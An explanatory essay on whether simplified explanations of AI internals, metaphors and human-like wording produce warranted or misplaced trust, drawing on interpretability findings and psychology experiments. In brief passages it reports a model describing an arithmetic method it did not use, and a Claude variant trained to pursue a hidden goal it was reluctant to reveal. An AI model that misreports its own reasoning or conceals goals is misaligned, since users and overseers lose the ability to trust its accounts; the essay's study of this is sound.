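# Do lay-friendly explanations of AI internals build warranted or misplaced trust?

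## What makes trust in an AI system warranted?

A lay-friendly explanation of an AI model tells people without technical training how the model works or why it gave a particular output. AI companies publish these explanations alongside their research, journalists retell them, and chatbots show users some of the model's working before an answer. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, observe that researchers who build explanation methods commonly name users' trust as a key motivation. But trust benefits users only if the system deserves it, and an explanation can increase their trust without improving either the system or their ability to judge it.

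### Model internals and the forms in which people meet them

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, does many rounds of arithmetic on them, and produces a score for each word or word fragment that could come next. The model's internals are the numbers it computes between input and output, along with any structure researchers find in them. That structure forms during training and isn't designed by hand. The engineers who built the model can print out every number without knowing what most of them stand for.

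Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. Much of it studies features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers link to a concept and name. For example, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how a version of Claude completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found activity that they linked to the word "rabbit", and the line ended in "rabbit". When they subtracted that pattern, the line ended in "habit" instead, which is some evidence that the pattern had the role its name suggests.

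Lay explanations of AI internals take several forms. Some are metaphors. Anthropic calls its method a "microscope", and in July 2026 it described one part of Claude's internal activity as "a privileged mental workspace". Axios reported this with its own metaphor in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). Others are short lessons on how models of this type work in general, for instance that they produce text from patterns in their training data. Heat maps colour the words of a text, or the regions of an image, by a score for how much each contributed to the output. Named features replace the numbers with a label such as "rabbit", and dashboards put several such readings on one screen.

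Another form is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of this trace. Of all these forms, the trace is the easiest to mistake for a direct view of the internals because it looks like written-down thinking, but it is still text that the model generates. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of several hundred thousand recorded chatbot exchanges, treats such text as part of how an answer is presented to the user and notes that it does not reveal internal computation.

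### Faithfulness and plausibility

Anthropic found that when the same version of Claude added 36 and 59, one path of computation approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. That method is correct arithmetic, but it is not what the model did, and a reader could not tell this from the wording of the reply.

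Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation that the model carried the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes more generally that a reasoning trace can lay out a valid path to a solution without matching the computation the model performed, and can leave out factors that affected the answer.

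How much this matters depends on what the reader does with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge weighs grounds that played no part in the prediction. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, by accurately describing the bad reasoning that led to it. Such an explanation would still help a reader who could recognise the reasoning as bad.

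Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to rate an explanation's faithfulness, they would not need the explanation, so people's ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to accept the answers with sensible-looking maps and would make fewer mistakes, although every map misdescribed what the model had done. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words a heat map marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which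 is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

In everyday speech, "trusting" a machine can mean either having a feeling about it or using it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguish the two. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

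People can trust a system too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They use "calibration" to mean the match between how much people trust a system and what it can do.

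Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by accident, so Jacovi and colleagues require more than a match. They define trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in the trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example is a model with a polished interface. A large budget tends to produce both a good model and a good interface, so someone who trusts the model because of its interface will often be right. But that trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if an engineer put a much worse model behind the same interface. A fluent explanation could produce unwarranted trust in the same way.

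Their account also requires specifying what the model is trusted to do. Jacovi and colleagues call the expected behaviour a contract, and a model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A contract might be to give right answers, protect private data, or treat groups of people equally. The invented heat map shows why the contract must be specified. If the model got worse, more punctuation would light up and trust would fall, so trust in its answers would pass the test, but trust that it reasons from the highlighted words would not.

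Jacovi and colleagues name two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust rests on evidence from outside the model's workings, such as test results, a record in use, or an expert's assessment. Intrinsic trust rests on the reasoning process itself, and requires a person to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their own idea of good reasoning. Most lay-friendly explanations aim at intrinsic trust. This is difficult for tasks that take expert knowledge, because a layperson has no prior idea of what good reasoning would be, and a simpler explanation does not give them one. For example, patients can follow a clear account of how a model reads a scan and still be unable to judge whether that is a sensible way to read one.

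Jacovi and colleagues describe a three-step experiment based on the definition: measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how far the trust was warranted. To test whether an explanation contributes to warranted trust, an experimenter would have to run the procedure with and without it and see whether trust followed the model's quality more closely when people had the explanation. A single trust rating collected after people read an explanation can't show this, and neither can ratings on trivial tasks, where a person who already knows the answer risks nothing by trusting the model.

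### One hundred answers

A hypothetical example shows how trust can rise without it being clear whether the trust is warranted. A model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. People who cannot look up the answers decide which ones to accept, and only some of these people see an explanation beside each answer.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 60 | 67 |
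| Right answers rejected (of 70) | 10 | 3 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 15 | 22 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | 15 | 8 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 75 | 75 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 20% | about 25% |

With the explanation, people accept 89 answers instead of 75, and they would very likely report more trust if asked. Over-reliance rises, with people accepting 73% of the wrong answers instead of 50%, while under-reliance falls, with people rejecting 4% of the right answers instead of 14%. They accept seven more wrong answers and seven more right ones, so they make no more correct decisions than before.

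The last row of the table corresponds to what Palod and colleagues call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This measure is informative, but they warn against using it alone, because someone who rejected almost every answer could score very well on it. Answering the question requires a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, separate from how readily they accept answers in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues for a separation of this kind, and signal detection theory is a standard tool for it in psychology.

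The theory supposes that each answer leaves the reader with some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions overlap, and the reader accepts whatever passes a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong answers make. The acceptance threshold, written c, is how good an answer has to look before the reader accepts it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the usual formulas to AI advice:

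d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers people accept, F is the share of wrong answers they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means people cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative c means people lean toward accepting answers.

Without the explanation, H is 60/70 and F is 15/30, which gives a d′ of about 1.07 and a c of −0.53. With it, H is 67/70 and F is 22/30, which gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of −1.17. Discrimination barely changed, but the threshold dropped substantially. The explanation may have made every answer look better, or people may have demanded less. The formulas cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the effect is the same for someone acting on the answers.

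A lower threshold is not bad in itself. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the rule for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, and describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. In the example, if both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c is about −0.8. The people without the explanation were slightly too strict and the people with it were too lenient, so both groups made equally many mistakes. If accepting a wrong answer does three units of harm and rejecting a right one does one, the explanation raises the total harm from 55 to 69. If those weights are reversed, it lowers the total from 45 to 31. So an explanation that only makes people more accepting can leave them better off when the model is mostly right and its errors do little harm, but a notice telling them to accept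 more answers would have had the same effect.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed 16 experimental conditions in which people received AI explanations, covering more than 50,000 decisions, and found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or threshold. Their results also suggest that people don't always accept too much AI advice. Across ten datasets without explanations, people whose own judgement conflicted with the AI's advice adopted it only 34% of the time when it was right and kept to their own view 80% of the time when it was wrong.

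Those percentages cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because a person who accepts an answer they had already reached has not relied on the AI for it. For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, see the advice, and then decide again. The invented example records no first decisions, so its d′ is not directly comparable with one computed from disagreements alone.

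All of these measures need an answer key, which records of ordinary use rarely include. Biswas and Lin found that users checked or challenged 28.7% of the chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and drew a relevant reply. The records do not show how many of those answers deserved to be checked or challenged, or what the users privately believed.

### Trust in an answer and confidence in a model's safety

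Accepting an answer requires trusting the model only on that question. Announcements about model internals often bear on the much broader question of whether a model is safe, including whether it would deceive its users or pursue an aim its developers did not intend. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, this is a different contract, and evidence for one contract need not support the other. A model can be excellent at chemistry questions and still be unsafe, so a user who has learned to spot its chemistry errors has learned little about its safety. Confidence in a model's safety beyond what the evidence shown supports is false reassurance. How much support a finding about internals can provide is a separate technical question.

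Most experiments measure only whether people accept or reject individual pieces of AI advice. The review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 such studies, 20 of which recruited laypeople or online crowd workers, with about 309 participants per study on average. These studies are good evidence of how non-specialists handle single answers, but at best indirect evidence about confidence in a system's safety.

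This gap exists because an experimenter can count the wrong answers in a set of 100, but nobody has a list of which released models are safe. The failures that matter most may be rare or may appear only in conditions that no one has tried. Experimenters could instead use models with known flaws. Anthropic describes a variant of Claude that researchers trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the goal showed up in its features. An experimenter could give people explanations of such a model and of an ordinary one, matched in style and length, and compare how safe they judged each to be. Readers who felt equally confident about both would be basing their trust on something other than the model's safety, such as the polish of the explanation.

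## Why does a simple account of a mechanism feel convincing?

Psychologists have studied for more than two decades why some explanations satisfy people more than they should. Participants mostly judged explanations of zippers, brains and blood pressure, and only a few experiments used AI. The results concern how plausible an explanation seems, since the experimenters usually wrote the explanations themselves and knew which ones explained little.

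### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of who is prone to the illusion, describes how they tested it. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding lower when asked again.

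The fall in self-rated understanding was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, for film plots, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not explain it. One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing what happens inside it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works and wants to know how to pair it, not how short-range radio operates. People who use a chatbot every day know a lot about how to use it, and they may mistake this for knowing how it works inside. According to *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, trying to explain one thing can also show people that they understand something unrelated less well than they thought.

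Rozenblit and Keil's participants first rated their understanding before reading any explanation, so the experiment shows that people start out overrating their understanding, but not whether a simplified account makes this worse. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers a reasonable conjecture that it might, if readers mistake an authority's shallow explanation for a deep one.

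In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training, using a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers. Participants saw a spreadsheet-like display of how much each input had pushed a prediction up or down, as calculated by a method called SHAP. Each explanation covered a single prediction, and participants had to work out from several of them how the model behaved in general. They felt they understood the model less well after the researchers examined their understanding. This is good evidence that the illusion extends to AI explanations. However, SHAP scores relate a model's inputs to its outputs and do not describe its internals. People who discover that they understand a model less well than they thought may also go on trusting it as before.

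### The appeal of lower-level detail

Detail that explains nothing can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) showed people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that didn't help explain the effect.

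*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) summarises the original experiment, in which 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts rated good and bad explanations. All three groups preferred the good ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience raised the bad explanations' ratings among novices and students but not among experts, who liked the good explanations less when it was included.

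Those groups were small, but a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, covered 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. Väth and colleagues' own results were mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, they asked 887 biology and biochemistry students to each rate one version of the curse-of-knowledge item from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed the rating of the bad one, from −0.04 to 0.07. This test used a single item, and biology students are hardly novices. In a preregistered online experiment with 430 people and 18 findings, the neuroscience raised ratings mostly among participants with less expertise, which is consistent with the original study.

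Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, found little support for the idea that colourful brain images have any special influence. In an experiment from *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, a brain image added nothing to text that already mentioned neuroscience. Jargon does not seem to be responsible for the effect either, since a technical term such as "fMRI imaging" had no more effect than "brain scans". Replacing the technical terms in an explanation with everyday words may therefore leave its unearned appeal intact.

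Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested whether the appeal comes from moving to a lower level, as when an explanation of the mind refers to the brain. They used six sciences, ordered so that a researcher might explain each in terms of the next: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. One item was about why male lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. A bad explanation was, in effect, that they often do this in the mating season, and its lower-level version added a sentence about testosterone.

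The 259 participants rated explanations from −3 to 3. Lower-level detail raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Quality mattered more than five times as much, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. When each science was analyzed separately, the effect of detail was clearly significant only for psychology. In social science, detail lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90. The more important result for trust is that detail mainly helped bad explanations among participants recruited online, raising their ratings from 0.52 to 0.99 while good ones rose only from 1.71 to 1.80. This shrank the gap by about a third, so the detail made these readers worse at telling good explanations from bad. The undergraduates showed no such pattern.

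The extra sentences may have improved the explanations in some way that the experts who checked them missed. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* (Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor, 2018) addresses this objection with a study that used no explanations. When asked which methods would help to answer various scientific questions, the 82 participants mostly chose methods from the same field or the one just below it, so people do not simply want the most fundamental account available. The article also cites a study in which bogus mathematics made readers rate research abstracts more highly. Of these results, that is perhaps the closest to AI, where the lower level consists of numbers.

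The appeal also depends on what readers already believe. In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound when its outcome agreed with their prior beliefs and rated the same study poorly when it did not.

### Easy texts and confidence in one's own judgement

Simple writing can change whom readers think they need to consult. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) calls this the easiness effect of science popularization. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes the experiment, in which 73 German adults imagined that a friend with a health problem had asked them about a claim, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. They then read a real article on the subject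 without knowing where it had appeared. Each person read four articles in all, two from publications for experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid *Bild*.

Both kinds of article increased belief in the claims, but the popular ones did so more. Readers of the popular articles were also more confident that they understood the issue and less likely to say they needed an expert. Real articles differ in many ways besides difficulty, including how much detail they give, so this experiment alone cannot show that ease was the cause. An earlier experiment, reported in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested the effect of ease more directly by replacing the technical terms in medical texts with familiar words. Readers of the easier versions agreed more with the claims, felt surer of their own judgement and were less inclined to consult an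 expert.

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found part of the same pattern with animated videos. They showed 179 university students, none studying psychology, either plain-language or technical summaries of four psychology studies. On seven-point scales, the plain versions scored higher for credibility (5.16 against 4.56) and for viewers' confidence that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). Viewers' readiness to make a decision without further information hardly differed. First watching a four-and-a-half-minute video that explained the easiness effect and how to counteract it made no difference. The video may have been too short, or people watching at home may not have paid attention, but the result gives little reason to think a brief warning is enough.

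Studies conflict on whether simple texts seem more credible. *Indicators of trustworthiness in lay-friendly research summaries* (Jonas, Kerwer and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,467 lay readers that varied how easy research summaries were and how scientific they sounded. Easiness did not affect how trustworthy readers found the text or its author, while a more scientific style raised both ratings. This is the largest of the easiness experiments described here, and it weighs against a general rule that simple texts seem more credible. It did not address Scharrer and colleagues' other finding, that readers of easy texts see less need for an expert.

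None of these studies shows that the extra confidence was a mistake. A plain summary can be accurate, and a reader who understands it may well be better placed to judge a study than one lost in technical terms. But understanding a summary is much easier than evaluating the research behind it, and readers may mistake the pleasant feeling of understanding the summary for having evaluated the research.

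### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation that is easy to follow and has the form of a reason may not need any content to be convincing. In an often-cited study by Langer and colleagues (1978), a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let her go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for a small request, when she had five pages to copy. 60% agreed when she gave no reason, 94% when she said she was in a rush, and 93% when she said only that she had to make copies, which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

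Eiband and colleagues adapted the small request to a mock-up nutrition app. Thirty people, ten per group, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who liked salad least, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, such as that the app needed their details because "they are necessary for the algorithm". The last group got explanations that mentioned calories and nutrients and showed how certain the system was.

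Two of the ten people who saw no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones. Nobody without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did. Some of those who saw empty explanations said they had put the algorithm's recommendation ahead of the mother's tastes because they wanted the best result for her.

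The sample is too small to support much of what readers might take from this. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 17% and 69%, so empty and real explanations could differ widely in effect despite the tie. Even the difference between zero salads and four is weak evidence, since chance would produce a split that uneven about 9% of the time. The difference in stated trust, nine people versus two, is harder to dismiss. But all 30 participants had a background in IT, and the researchers reported their results descriptively, without statistical tests. They presented the study as a reason to run larger ones, and recommended that experimenters compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation.

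Ooge, Kato and Verbert made that comparison in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, with 37 adolescents using a website that recommended maths exercises. Telling students that the algorithm had calculated the recommendation raised trust no more than giving no reason. Real explanations raised trust above both when the researchers combined several questions, but not when they asked about trust directly. The study suggests the opposite of what Eiband and colleagues found, but with about a dozen students per group, it is no more decisive than theirs.

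A bogus explanation, unlike an empty one, offers reasons, but they had nothing to do with the output. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the answers of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also saw explanations that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people with explanations ever switched to the AI's answer, compared with ten of the 40 without. Yet the explanation group reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55, averaged across the questions, on a scale from −2 to 2.

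Neither difference is strong evidence, because the first was not statistically significant and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. In both groups, people adopted the AI's answer only about 8% of the time when it contradicted theirs, so there was little room for the explanations to lower that rate. The comments are more informative. Most of those who answered found the explanations plausible, and nobody pointed out that some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI could not have known about because it had only the lyrics, artist and country.

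Bogus reasons had a clearer effect in a larger experiment by Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), *Explaining the Unexplainable*. The 162 participants judged whether a patient had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day, or whether water was safe to drink. They gave an answer, saw the prediction of a system called SAL3, and could then change their answer. SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers selected cases so that it was right exactly half the time. The explanations falsely suggested that SAL3 had based its guesses on data, but the data themselves were real, such as the fact that 86.36% of people with similar characteristics were at low risk.

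When SAL3 disagreed with a participant, the odds that the participant switched to its answer were 2.18 times as high with an explanation as without. The confidence interval was 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be slight or very large. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers and said they trusted the system more. Among those with no confidence in their first answer, an estimated 87% switched with an explanation and 71% without. Among those who were confident in their first answer, about 14% switched with an explanation and 10% without.

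Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that explanations affect trust most when people cannot check the output themselves. This would explain why their results differ from those of the Eurovision study. Participants in that study answered questions on a subject people have intuitions about, and got about two-thirds of them right unaided. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two experiments differed in many other ways and Sadeghi and colleagues used only hard tasks.

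### Predictions for accounts of model internals

Anthropic has described how Claude planned a rhyme around the word "rabbit." If the illusion of explanatory depth applies, people who read a short version of this account will rate their understanding of how Claude writes higher than they would after trying to explain it step by step. Chromik and colleagues observed a similar decline in self-rated understanding with SHAP scores. An experimenter could repeat the test with an account of internals by asking readers what Claude would do with a different couplet, and why.

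The research on lower-level detail predicts that readers will overrate a statement such as "the model wrote about a rabbit because its rabbit feature was active". On its own, this is close to the circular explanations that Weisberg and colleagues used, since the feature's name already refers to rabbits. If a journalist mentions the feature but leaves out Anthropic's test of subtracting it, the account loses most of its explanation but perhaps little of its appeal. However, none of the studies of lower-level detail used AI, and the effect reversed in social science, so we can't assume it occurs in every field. Researchers could test it directly by adding a sentence about an irrelevant feature to good and bad explanations of a chatbot's behaviour and checking whether readers could still tell them apart.

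If the findings on easy texts apply to AI, people who read a simple account of a model's internals should feel readier to decide for themselves whether the model is safe, and less inclined to ask what specialists think. Scharrer and colleagues used medical articles and Salzmann and colleagues used psychology studies, so their work doesn't test this prediction on AI either. Ignoring specialists would be a serious mistake where their assessment is the best evidence a layperson has.

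Only empty and bogus explanations have been tested several times on AI systems, or on mock-ups that participants took for AI, and the results differ. If Sadeghi and colleagues are right about why the results differ, explanations of model internals belong with the stroke and rainfall predictions, because few readers could check the explanation or a safety claim based on it. But their participants judged single predictions, with explanations built from the input data. Readers might be more or less suspicious of an account of internals offered as evidence that a model is safe.

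## Do metaphors and human-like wording change trust in AI?

Several experiments have tested whether describing AI products, or AI in general, in human-like terms changes how much people trust them. In most of these experiments the wording made little difference, while claims about how capable a system was had clearer effects. Critics worry that human-like language makes the public trust AI more than it should, and such language is common. Anthropic called its article on Claude's internals *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, and people often say that chatbots think, decide and hallucinate.

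### What people say AI is like

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". The sample matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and education. They kept 11,790 valid answers and sorted most of them into 20 types. In the most common types, people compared AI to a calculator or other tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) or an assistant (8%). About 1% of people compared it to a god, and 57 compared it to a thief.

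The same people then answered questions about how much they trusted AI. Those who called it a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI tools together accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 types of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding scores for how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor made AI sound raised it to 21%. These scores are rough because software assigned them. For example, it rated "It grinds my gears" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold.

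These figures do not show that a metaphor makes anyone trust AI. People chose their own metaphors, and those who already trusted AI were probably more likely to choose flattering ones. A separate experience could also explain both answers. For example, an illustrator who finds imitations of her drawings online may call AI a thief and distrust it, and offering her a different metaphor would not change her mind. The order of the questions could also have contributed, since participants gave their metaphor first and may have kept their later answers consistent with it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot establish cause.

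*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such correlations arise. In the experiment, 270 Reddit users were randomly assigned to see an AI assistant display either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. Users who thought the assistant more intelligent also found it more human-like and rated its ability, integrity and benevolence more highly. But neither the number of functions nor the rationale reliably changed any of these ratings. The ratings may have been correlated only because some people have a better opinion of AI than others.

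Still, metaphors can change opinions on other subjects. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which describing crime as a "virus" instead of a "beast" made people more likely to favour rehabilitation over punishment. To find out whether the same happens with AI, researchers have to choose the wording themselves and randomly assign it to participants.

### Human-like and plain descriptions

In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) wrote two short pitches for each of 16 fictitious products, one human-like and one plain. They used four kinds of human-like wording. Some pitches presented the product as a thinker that knows, believes or decides, and others as an agent that monitors or chooses. Others used biological terms such as "neural networks", or described users asking the product things and the product telling them things. The plain pitch for a personal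 assistant called Cameron used "automatic pattern matching" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The 954 participants compared pairs of products of the same type, such as two drones or two legal advisers, one with a human-like pitch and the other with a plain one. They were asked which product they would be more likely to trust for themselves, which they thought would give its users better output, or both in turn. They chose the product with the human-like pitch in 2,544 of 4,985 choices about personal trust (51%) and 2,529 of 4,968 choices about output (51%). With so many choices, the experiment would very probably have detected an average preference as small as 53%.

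Some products were exceptions. In the first of two rounds, Inie and colleagues used verbs of thinking in the human-like pitches for recommendation apps and personal assistants, and participants chose those pitches 56.5% of the time when judging personal trust. In the second round, the researchers moved those verbs to tutoring and shopping apps, where participants chose the human-like pitches only about half the time. For recommendation apps and assistants, the human-like pitches now used verbs of action, and participants still chose them 55% of the time. Human-like wording may suit some products better than others, but the researchers made dozens of comparisons, so chance could account for some of these differences.

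Every participant read human-like and plain pitches side by side and had to choose between the products, so the choices could not show whether human-like wording had raised their trust in AI products generally. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that seemed less bad.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one version. Participants read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or recommendation systems. The researchers had edited the excerpts to make the wording more or less human-like. For example, the more human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", where the other version had "the mechanisms behind them".

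Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, how far testing can prevent harm, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes in each group using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive.

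This null result might only mean that people's opinions of AI were too settled to change in a single session, or that the answer scales were too coarse to register a small shift. To check, Hou and colleagues gave 97 other people articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and became less confident in safety testing (Bayes factor of about 37). A single reading can therefore change opinions on these two questions, and human-like wording had no comparable effect on either.

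The check is limited, though, because the warnings clearly shifted only two of the 13 measures. This makes the null results on the other measures harder to interpret. Participants also answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, which may explain part of the shift in their confidence. The comparison between human-like and plain wording doesn't have this problem, because both groups answered the same questions. Of all the measures in these experiments, confidence in safety testing comes closest to confidence in a model's safety.

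### Descriptions that also make claims

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) found that wording had an effect, but it favoured machine-like language. In the experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. The article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither, and it emphasised either progress or risk.

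When the article emphasised risk, machine-like wording raised trust in the AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the version that used neither kind of wording. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the article emphasised progress, the estimated benefit of machine-like wording was zero. The researchers had expected the wording to help most in the progress article. They suggest that it reassured readers who had just learned about the risks and was redundant for those who had read about progress.

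Calling a system "precise" or "objective" also makes a claim about how well it works, so readers who believe the claim have a reason to trust the system. The experiment therefore separates wording from content less cleanly than Hou and colleagues did.

In a second experiment, Silva Luna and colleagues had 868 people talk to a chatbot. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others talked to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and a concise, factual style. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai but did not trust it significantly more or less than InfoBot. However, *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had human-like features. Building a system to seem human is different from describing it in human terms, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

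Describing a system as more advanced can also change how people treat it. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students a practice job interview and later showed them scores for how concise and how anxious their answers had been. The students believed an AI had produced the scores, but trained people had scored everyone by the same method. Half the students read that a graduate student had built a "basic" model using 150 interview transcripts, and the others read that Meta had built an "advanced" one using 63 million news articles.

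Students who thought the model was advanced rated their own answers closer to its scores. They also moved their earlier ratings further toward those scores and were more willing to apply its advice. This deference would have been reasonable if the description had been true, and the students had no way of knowing it was false. Their stated trust was also slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 21 people in each group, this is weak evidence that trust was unchanged, and a larger sample might well have shown an effect.

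However, information about AI's abilities does not always affect trust. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italians read about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu. They then rated imaginary AI applications in medicine, insurance and personal relationships. Neither text about AI produced significantly more trust than the recipe. The area of use mattered much more. People trusted the insurance applications most and the relationship applications least.

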